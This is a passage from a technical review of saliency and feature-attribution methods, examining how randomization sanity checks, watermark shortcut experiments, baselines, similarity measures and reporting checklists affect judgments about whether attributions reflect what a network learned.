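Pixel brightness affects the gradient only by switching ReLUs on or off. A one-dimensional example shows the consequence, using the filter (2, −3, 2) and part of a row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 5.

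| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Wherever the brightness is constant, all nearby ReLUs are in the same state, and the gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The jump switches off one ReLU, which changes the gradient at three pixels. In a map of absolute values, only pixel 4 stands out.

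Adebayo and colleagues state this more generally than the formula allows. With the filter (1, 1, 1), every ReLU stays active and the gradient is 3 at every pixel, so the map shows no edge. One NIPS reviewer also doubted that edges must appear, and another pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer is itself close to an edge detector, so a map of edges might describe it correctly. The map is correct in the example above, because brightening pixel 4 slightly raises the output four times as much as brightening pixel 1. The analysis shows that edges can appear in a map without any training, so they aren't evidence that the network has learned something.

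A method can produce maps full of edges and still depend on the model. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector and found that, in a trained network, guided backpropagation also removes some of the background. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Randomizing all of the network's weights changed these maps substantially. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, the Pearson correlation between the maps before and after was only 0.28.

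### What a failure or a pass means

An attribution that stays the same when the weights change can't help with a task that depends on the weights, such as finding out why a model makes a certain mistake. If it stays the same when the labels change, it can't explain how the model relates images to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of attribution maps for CT scans. If the maps stay the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, they don't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

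Passing the tests is much less informative than failing them. A program that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights and returned noise would pass both tests, because any change to the weights would produce completely different noise. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. In 2018, a NIPS reviewer similarly wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

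Adebayo and colleagues also limit their own claims, calling the paper a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods." A map that doesn't depend on the weights may still depend on the network's architecture, and so be useful for a task that needs only the architecture. They normalised every map before comparing it, which hides properties such as completeness. They also note that researchers don't yet have a good measure of how similar two maps look to a person.

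These claims are also narrower than the group's earlier ones. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations in general, and included the gradient among the methods with remarkably consistent maps. In the later paper, the gradient passes the randomization tests.

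The label test also has a weakness. One NIPS reviewer observed that the features a network uses to memorise an image may be the same ones that help to classify it, so a map could stay the same and still correctly show what the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds the 2018 results. The next section discusses this objection and the choice of measure.

### Watermarks that a model did or didn't learn to use

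A model with random weights is an extreme case, and users more often want to know which of several plausible things a trained model has learned. In a famous example from 2019, LRP maps for a classifier that separated horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was much more common in one class than in the other. Many people took this as proof that attributions can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut.

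Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that conclusion with a controlled version of the case. They made three data sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The team trained convolutional networks on each data set, with five random splits of the data and five random initialisations per split.

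The networks trained on the first data set learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. These networks' AUROC was 92% on new images with the same watermark pattern but fell to 79% when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with balanced watermarks scored about 89% on every version of the test images.

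The researchers then explained each network's outputs for the same test images with and without the watermark. They took the absolute values of the scores and divided the average inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's area gets no more importance than the rest. They computed the same ratio for two comparison maps that involve no model: the output of a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, and the photograph itself.

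For all five attribution methods, the ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever data the network was trained on. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

| Map | Watermark in the test image or not | Training data, all three sets | Training data, informative or balanced watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
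| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 15% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Photograph itself | 51% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters most for finding shortcuts. Networks that had learned to use the watermark as a clue gave it only very slightly more importance than networks for which it was uninformative, so someone who saw the watermark light up in a map couldn't have told which of the two kinds of network they had. The larger figures in the middle column come mainly from the networks that had never seen a watermark, which gave it the most importance.

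Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, or how much a feature stands out in the image, drives attributions more than what the model has learned. In a second experiment that supports this, they trained networks to separate 15,000 photographs of animals from 15,000 of vehicles, described by hue, lightness and saturation. In one data set, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In another, they darkened and brightened photographs equally often in each class, and in a third they gave every photograph the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the first data set relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 97% to 64% on the balanced images. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter photographs and less in darker ones, whatever the training data. The exception was deconvolution, whose scores for lightness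 depended on the manipulation only in networks for which lightness had been informative.

### How much of the effect is the baseline

Another experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests a more specific cause for some of these results. They reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. But with GradientSHAP and the epsilon rule of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks that had seen watermarks in training. With deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule, the watermark still raised the importance of its area.

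Like the earlier switch from Celsius to kelvins, the new code moved the zero baseline, here from black to white. A bright watermark is now close to the baseline, so its input multiplier is small. For these three methods, "salient" partly means "far from zero", and another baseline might have given a different result. Reversing the code doesn't change an edge detector's output, so the resemblance to edges can't explain why the attributions reversed.

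Other design choices may make the attributions look less informative than they are. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discard the signs that distinguished trained from random networks in the 2018 tests. A network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" might give it consistently positive scores, while another network gives it equally large scores of both signs. The percentages for training data also include test images without a watermark, where the training data made almost no visible difference. The study left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed in 2018. It used one type of convolutional network for each task and, as many users would, the software's default settings.

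What counts as a correct attribution is also open to question, because a network may use a feature that carries no information about the class. Suppose one pixel records an animal's fur plus the watermark and a second pixel records only the watermark. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so the second pixel affects the output although it doesn't indicate whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. They reject suppression as the main explanation for the watermark's high importance, because the importance was also high in networks trained without watermarks. But those networks may have reacted to the watermark, since their AUROC was 90% on clean images and 87% when half the images had one. High importance could then correctly describe what influenced the output for an image and still be useless for finding out what the network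 learned from its training data.

For that purpose, measuring the drop in AUROC when watermarks became equally common on cats and dogs worked better than any of the maps, although it was the simplest measurement in the study. Networks that relied on the watermarks lost 13 percentage points, while those trained on balanced watermarks lost nothing.

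## How the settings of a randomization test change its verdict

Someone who runs a randomization test must choose whether to keep the signs of the scores, which pixels to compare, which task to train the network on, which layers to randomize and how to measure similarity. Several of these choices can turn a fail into a pass.

### Signs and shared zeros

The workshop version of the 2018 study reported that integrated gradients for handwritten digits barely changed as more of the network became random. Sundararajan and Taly (*A Note About*, 2018) traced this to the choices to ignore the signs of the scores and to include the black pixels in the comparison. The two researchers helped invent integrated gradients, so they had a stake in the answer, but their argument is easy to check.

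Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they score zero under any model. As in the earlier example of a 100-pixel digit, these shared zeros raise the correlation between absolute scores. Suppose a share z of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated. For a large image, the expected Spearman correlation is then:

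ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This gives 0 when there are no shared zeros, 0.86 when they make up half the image, and 0.98 when they make up 80%. In a simulation with 784 scores, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, Sundararajan and Taly also got more than 0.8 when half the scores were zero.

They then randomized a digit classifier from the output layer down and averaged the correlation over 50 images.

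| Scores | Pixels compared | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | All | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values | Only those that aren't black | About 0.4 |
| Signed | All | 0 |

The correlation in the second row stays at 0.4 because the input multiplier puts the image's brightness into both maps. If the slopes are random draws from a normal distribution, a pixel with a brightness of 1 ranks above one with a brightness of 0.2 87% of the time. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by random slopes, the average correlation between two such maps was 0.424. We should therefore expect a correlation near 0.4 when the map contains nothing the network learned.

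Keeping the signs of the scores also changes what the test shows. In one test that drew positive and negative scores in separate colours, parts of an "8" changed colour as the network became random. In the trained network, whole strokes had the same sign, while in the random ones the strokes broke up. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero, which a map scaled to its own range can't show. Part of that fall may come from the new weights, whose standard deviation was only 0.01, because small weights produce small outputs.

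Adebayo and colleagues published the full paper four months later. It included the signed correlations, which again fell to zero for integrated gradients. None of its four similarity measures excludes the black pixels, although its experiment with random vectors deals with the related effect of the input multiplier. The verdict on integrated gradients thus changed from a plain failure to a mixed result.

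Whether the signed or the absolute-value comparison matters more depends on how people use the scores. Dropping the signs discards part of the explanation, but someone looking at a picture of absolute values sees only what is compared in the first two rows of the table. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of the 2018 measures separated trained from random networks even where the maps looked much the same. Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to study how viewers read these maps, and they don't claim to have shown that attributions are trustworthy.

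### With and without the input multiplier

If the multiplier carries the image into the map, removing the multiplier should make integrated gradients more sensitive to the weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this on photographs with an Inception network and on sentences with BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They randomized both networks from the top down.

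| Data and measure | With multiplier | Without multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | About twice the value without it | About half the value with it |
| Photographs, Spearman correlation | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Sentences, cosine similarity | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Without the multiplier, the maps of photographs looked random once the top three groups of layers were randomized, whereas the outlines remained with it. Removing DeepLIFT's multiplier also made the method sensitive to the weights. In a label randomization test on MNIST, the digit stayed visible with the multiplier and almost vanished without it.

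Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to the model's weights for text than for images, but their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Their appendix gives Spearman correlations for both, and the median is near zero for photographs and for sentences. The multiplier most clearly affects SSIM, which depends on where light and dark fall in the picture.

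The multiplier should still cause less trouble with text, because a token's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding. Let d be the list of differences between those numbers and the baseline. If the slopes are independent random draws with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the token's score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of d. Tokens with differences of (3, −4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so the multiplier gives neither an advantage. Pixels vary much more in their distance from the baseline, because many lie exactly at it and others far from it.

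Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at the attributions with and without the multiplier, which shows how much of a map comes from the input.

Their experiments also suggest that integrated gradients may be computed less accurately in a random network. They measured infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for an altered input and the actual change. For integrated gradients with the multiplier, the average over ten photographs rose from 2.8 in the trained network to 12.7 million with the top three groups of layers random. They suggest that random weights make the output rougher, so a sum over a fixed number of steps approximates the integral poorly. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function lowered the infidelity sharply. Part of the increase may only reflect larger outputs, because infidelity grows with the square of the output's scale.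 But if the approximation does get worse, the maps of the trained and random networks can differ because of numerical error, and the test then overstates the method's sensitivity. A tester can check for this by increasing the number of steps until the random network's map stops changing.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network happens to form a usable representation of the image, its map may reasonably highlight the digit, as may a trained network's map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that two such maps can look the same even if the method is not at fault. Most ImageNet photographs raise a similar difficulty because they show one centred object.

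They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should leave out part of the picture. In the simplest task, they randomly chose half of the MNIST images, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to identify the damaged ones. For intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random network.

In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also placed two small photographs side by side and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In the example they show, an espresso beside a baboon, the trained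 network's map highlights the espresso, while a random network's map highlights both photographs.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, but the differences they describe are large.

They describe the problem with the 2018 tests as confounding. In their causal graph, the task affects both the trained model and the choice of images, and the image affects the map. This creates an indirect path from model to map, via the task and the image. They propose to remove its influence by averaging over tasks:

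Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

Here S is the map for image x, M_t is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. The 2018 tests already compare both models on the same image, which blocks the indirect path in this graph because that path runs through the image. "Confounding" is therefore the wrong diagnosis. Their experiments do support a simpler objection, that a result on one task may not hold on another.

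The results also fit the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional filters remove parts of the image from these maps. A network that learns to ignore baboons may do so in its lower layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random ones, and that comparison can't show whether the upper layers have any influence. A more informative test would use the same pictures but randomize only the last layers.

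They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both methods they tried can meet it.

### Why noise gets a good score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with two kinds of test that disagreed when run on three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better on this test than the same three methods.

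One reason is that the randomization test rewards noise. In the formula for SSIM, the covariance of two patches appears in the numerator. If two maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average, and SSIM is close to zero however little the maps have to do with the model. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given patch means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance minimises the expected absolute value of SSIM. The minimum is at most:

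c₂ / (σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂)

This comes to 0.011 when each patch has a variance of 0.04 and c₂ is 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1.

Partial noise also improves a method's test result. Suppose a method returns the same pattern for every model, plus fresh noise each time. If the pattern has variance 1 and the noise has variance v, two maps have covariance 1 and each has variance 1 + v. If their means are equal and SSIM's small constants are negligible, their SSIM is 1/(1 + v).

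| Variance of the noise | SSIM between two maps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.10 |

With a noise variance of v = 4, the method appears to respond strongly to randomization, although its pattern never changes. Switching to another measure doesn't necessarily help, because the Pearson correlation in this example is also 1/(1 + v).

This matters for the 2018 results because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise. Multiplying the gradients by the input keeps much of that noise, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients remove some of it by averaging. The low similarity of gradient maps before and after randomization therefore reflects both noise and sensitivity to the model's weights, and the score can't separate the two.

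### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should often keep some of its structure, because randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. They write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomized part. If a pixel doesn't affect φ, it doesn't affect f either, whatever g is, so it should score close to zero both before and after randomization. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant each time.

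Strong activations also tend to keep their influence under randomization. Suppose two units have activations of 5 and 1, and the next layer gives them independent random weights from the same normal distribution. If the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker unit's contribution is larger only about 6% of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups of units. The regions that activate the last trained layer most are therefore likely to dominate the map even when everything above that layer is random. The signs of the contributions still change with the weights, so the effect is strongest when the test compares absolute values.

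Skip connections, which copy the output of one layer directly to a later one, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, which has many of them, randomizing a single layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their original values. When the randomized layer was near the top, the LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance went through the skip connection. A complete change in the map would have been misleading, because the network itself had changed only a little.

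These arguments explain why zero similarity is the wrong target, but they don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. The theory of Nie and colleagues predicts that it will recover the image even in a network with no trained layers. The occlusion test doesn't settle the matter either. In a photograph of a single animal, blurring the animal lowers the score of the correct class, so a map that only finds the animal does well even if it would look the same for every other class. The result also depends on the replacement pixels, as in the earlier tests of baselines. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, but prefer it because it is applied to the trained network that people use.

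### A requirement, not a ranking

Defenders of the randomization tests can reply that nobody should have used the scores to rank methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. On this view, noise passing is unsurprising, because it meets this one requirement but would fail others.

Binder and colleagues largely agree. They say that their results don't contradict the original claim that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, and they recommend using the similarity score only for a yes-or-no answer. They criticize the later practice of treating a lower score as better.

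The reply answers the objection about noise, but a yes-or-no test still needs a pass mark, and the right one depends on how much of the network's behaviour survives randomization. An SSIM of 0.4 might indicate an insensitive method in one network and a correct map in another with many skip connections. Binder and colleagues suggest measuring only the parts of the explanation that ought to change, for example by leaving out what passes through the skip connections. They concede that this is hard to define in general and may require a different procedure for each architecture.

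### Two repaired versions

In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two modified versions of the original randomization test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). They developed the modified tests further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

Smooth MPRT reduces noise by adding small perturbations to copies of the input, computing an attribution for each copy and averaging the results before comparing the trained and random networks. In the example with the fixed pattern and a noise variance of 4, averaging 50 copies with independent noise would reduce the variance to 0.08. SSIM would rise from 0.20 to 0.93, and the test would show that the pattern never changes.

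Because Smooth MPRT averages maps over noisy copies of the input, applying it to the plain gradient tests something close to SmoothGrad. A verdict on the smoothed map may not hold for the single map that a user sees. The tester also has to choose how much noise to add and how many copies to average over.

Efficient MPRT compares the entropy of the attribution, a measure of its disorder, before and after randomizing the whole network, instead of using a similarity measure. A method passes if its maps become more disordered. This avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, since a map that is already noise before randomization can't become much more disordered. It also removes the need to compute a map for every layer.

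But this version adds the assumption that a random network should produce a messier explanation than a trained one. If the scores of four features change from (8, 1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 8), the most important feature becomes the least important, but the entropy stays the same. A method that gave a random network an equally tidy map of the wrong object would fail the test, even though its output depends completely on the weights. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions made the test more reliable in their experiments.

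### How researchers run the test now

No standard version of the randomization test has emerged. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found neither a standard protocol nor agreement on which measures to use. Four studies from 2026 show how much the choice still matters.

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) trained small classifiers for medical images that produce their own map of how much each of 196 patches supports a class. The study compared maps from trained and fully random networks for 28 images. It included RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. The last column of the table gives the fraction of the top tenth of patches that the two maps share, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

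| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map hardly changed when measured by cosine similarity, but the other two measures show that almost nothing of its original ranking was left. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and of similar size. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1. Angelakis warns against relying on cosine similarity for this reason, but still calls integrated gradients the most sensitive method on all four measures in the study. The figures support this for cosine similarity and for a fourth measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But integrated gradients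 changed less than any other method in this table when measured by the overlap of top patches.

The main text of *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and the similarity of edge directions, but not SSIM. The paper introduces a method that treats the backward pass through a network as a game and includes a family of LRP rules as a special case. In a vision transformer with all its weights random, the maps from one of these rules still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in magnitude with the originals, the highest of any method tested. The study also found that relevance took very different routes through the trained and random networks from the first random layer onwards, even where the maps looked alike. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but adding up the routes into a map removed much of that dependence. The study acknowledges that the rule still fails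 the test for someone who sees only the map.

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) randomized Aurora, a large weather forecasting model, and compared how much the attribution scores varied across the map before and after. With integrated gradients, the variation fell to about 0.006% of its original level in 15 runs, leaving almost constant maps. Integrated gradients passed the test, but a drop in variation alone would be weak evidence. A method that returned the input multiplied by the model's output would also show a huge drop if the random model's output were tiny, even though the map's pattern would stay the same. Rescaling both maps before comparing them would reveal the unchanged pattern, but would also hide a real loss of magnitude.

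The most careful design is that of Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, who studied integrated gradients in another weather model. They randomized all its weights with five seeds and made four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trained model and random model | Sensitivity to the learned weights |
| Two random models | Similarity due to the architecture and input alone |
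| Trained model's attribution and the input | How far the attribution copies the input |
| Random model's attribution and the input | The same, without any learning |

The second row gives the missing threshold for passing the test. The study's model has a skip connection that copies a field's previous value to the output, so even two random models should give similar attributions. Training has changed the attributions if they are less similar to a random model's than two random models' attributions are to each other. This was true for both hurricane forecasts in the study, and tests on 100 other predictions gave the same result. The attribution maps had almost no correlation with the input maps, but the ranking of whole fields, such as temperature or humidity, was still related to how large the inputs were.

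Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation for the maps because most scores are close to zero and would inflate a Spearman correlation, much like the black pixels in MNIST. They conclude that integrated gradients does fairly well in this setting, contrary to its reputation. Unlike the 2018 test, theirs kept the signs, used the average climate as the baseline and explained a forecast instead of a class, so the result doesn't show which of these made the difference.

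### Which of the 2018 findings survive

| Finding in 2018 | Main objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input look similar after randomization | Absolute values, shared zeros and the multiplier | True of many unsigned maps, but not of the signed scores |
| Guided backpropagation barely changes | The choice of task | The lower layers can affect the map, but the upper layers have little influence |
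| The gradient changes | Noise lowers the similarity score | It does depend on the weights, but the score doesn't show how well it explains them |
| Grad-CAM changes | SSIM stays high | Its dependence on the upper layers follows from its formula |

The finding about guided backpropagation is the most secure, because part of its evidence, Nie and colleagues' altered panda photograph, involves no randomization. Noise, skip connections and the choice of random weights can't explain why the map for that photograph hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld show that the method can still help find which object a network has learned to ignore. But someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another needs a map that depends on the layers where the network makes that choice.

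In a linear model, the gradient passes the test whatever the similarity score, because the gradient is the list of weights and changing the weights necessarily changes the attribution. In a deep network, a tester can estimate how much of the change is noise by computing maps for several slightly altered copies of the same image in the trained network. If those maps differ from one another as much as they differ from the random network's map, the low similarity is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

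## Proposed remedies: reporting, axioms, averaging and task-specific tests

A randomization test can rule out a method, but if two methods pass and give conflicting attributions, the user still has to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often people face that choice and how they make it. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

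### Disagreement between methods with different names

The interviewees mostly looked for differences in the top features, their signs or their rankings. All but one thought the scores themselves weren't comparable across methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures, four of which use only the features with the largest absolute scores. Suppose two explanations score four features (5, −4, 3, 1) and (6, 3, 4, −1), and we compare the top three.

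| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | In common and at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | In common and with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same rank and same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over the chosen features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

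They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One data set came from COMPAS, a tool that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On this data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We should expect this, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

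Agreement varied widely elsewhere. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP when the features were whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when the features were single pixels. Krishna and colleagues give no overall median, so the figure of "below 0.5" that Sarpong and Commey attribute to them is a loose summary.

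In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS data. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). At least one participant gave the better answer that the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with a baseline or a description of local behaviour.

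The paper also reports that 86% of responses, from 12 of 14 people, showed either arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements or no idea how to resolve them. Seven people had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used another measure, such as fidelity to the model.

We can't compare these results directly with the disagreement between two runs of SHAP. Two runs with different background samples estimate the same quantity, while the gradient and integrated gradients would differ even with perfect settings. Krishna and colleagues removed most of the sampling error by adding steps and samples until the scores stopped changing much. But their appendix doesn't state the baseline for integrated gradients or the background for SHAP, so settings may explain some of the disagreement between methods.

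The measures also have different chance levels. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement on the COMPAS data can't fall below 0.6, and it averages 0.71 for random rankings. For the top three of ten features, the average for random rankings is 0.3.

### Reporting every choice

Sarpong and Commey argue that a study that omits its settings has reported an underdetermined quantity. They propose a ten-item checklist, which the table shows filled in for an invented loan applicant.

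| Item | Invented SHAP report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, training and output | XGBoost model trained on 40,000 loans; log-odds of default within a year |
| 2. Features and display | 12 columns, ungrouped; signed bars without rescaling |
| 3. Baseline or reference | 1,000 random training rows, seed 7; average log-odds of −2.0 |
| 4. Value function | Marginal; all absent features come from the same row |
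| 5. Path, coalitions or sampling | TreeExplainer, exact calculation over all coalitions |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness holds for log-odds but not for probabilities; unused features score zero |
| 7. Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | No sampling of coalitions; over 20 redrawn backgrounds, the debt score has a standard deviation of 0.04 |
| 8. Sanity check | Signed scores have an average Spearman correlation of 0.05 with those from a model trained on shuffled labels |
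| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Replacing debt and missed payments with background values lowers the log-odds by 1.3 on average; a 1% change in income moves no score by more than 0.03 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Debt and income are correlated, so some mixed rows are unrealistic |

The applicant's log-odds are −0.8, a probability of about 31%. Debt scores 0.9, missed payments 0.5, income −0.3, and the other nine features 0.1 in total. The scores add up to 1.2, which is −0.8 minus −2.0.

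The checklist has no item for the software version, though updates to both shap and Captum have changed their calculations. A complete report would therefore need an eleventh line with the versions of shap and XGBoost.

A filled-in checklist can easily mislead. In their own example, also a credit model, Sarpong and Commey claim "no sampling error" with 1,000 reference rows, but a random background of that size put two features in the wrong order in 13% of draws in the earlier linear example.

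Their example also measures faithfulness by infidelity under small random noise. If the program multiplies the noise directly by the SHAP scores, as in the usual definition, even a correct attribution scores badly. For f = 3a at a = 2, with a baseline of zero, the SHAP score is 6. Multiplying that score by a change of 0.1 in *a* predicts a change of 0.6 in the output, but the real change is 0.3. There are many other measures, and Dembinsky and colleagues sort those in the literature into 41 groups.

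The main objection to this remedy is that a complete report shows what someone calculated but not whether it was the right calculation. An analyst could try 20 backgrounds, keep the one that puts a convenient feature first, and fill in all ten items truthfully. Fixing the settings before seeing any scores, or publishing the results for every setting tried, would prevent this.

A rejected applicant may also have little use for ten technical entries. In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika proposes a shorter "Shapley Card" that includes the purpose of the explanation and the people the applicant is compared with. Pliatsika argues that the purpose should determine the settings. For a student with a B+, one could use students with an A− as the background, which changes the values that fill in absent features, or define success as getting an A− and explain that output instead of the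 grade itself. Pliatsika calls for guidelines that link questions to settings, but doesn't supply them.

### What published studies report

Reviews give only indirect evidence of how often researchers report these choices. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies and found incomplete reporting of feature definitions and of the rationale for explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explainability methods, most often SHAP. Few of the studies in that review shared code or a usable model, so readers usually can't look up a missing setting. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) reports that many studies pick "important" features by looking at SHAP plots, without a statistical test. These reviews'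 main findings don't include how many studies state a baseline, a background sample or a software version, so that share remains unclear.

Studies vary widely in how much detail they report about SHAP. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) names the explainer and output for each type of model and describes the background as 100 training patients drawn once per data split. *Application of interpretable machine learning algorithms to predict distant metastasis in osteosarcoma* reports using shap version 0.39.0. The SHAP paragraph in *Association between clinical characteristics within 6 h of ICU admission* explains Shapley values but names no explainer, background or package version. Readers can't safely assume a standard background, because Yuan and colleagues note that the SHAP documentation suggests 100 random rows but published studies have used other sizes.

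### Fixing the choice by axioms

Axioms could remove the choice of method instead of documenting it, if everyone accepts a list of conditions that only one method meets. Sarpong and Commey argue more modestly that axioms turn an argument about which attribution is correct into an explicit decision about which properties to keep.

But people then disagree about the axioms. Shapley's uniqueness theorem takes the value function as given, and rival theorems single out Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, as the section on absent features explained. Completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused features also don't determine the baseline, as the first section showed. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find that removing the baseline from completeness doesn't help, because the axioms then contradict each other. If a model always outputs 5, every feature is unused and must score zero, but the scores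 would have to add up to 5.

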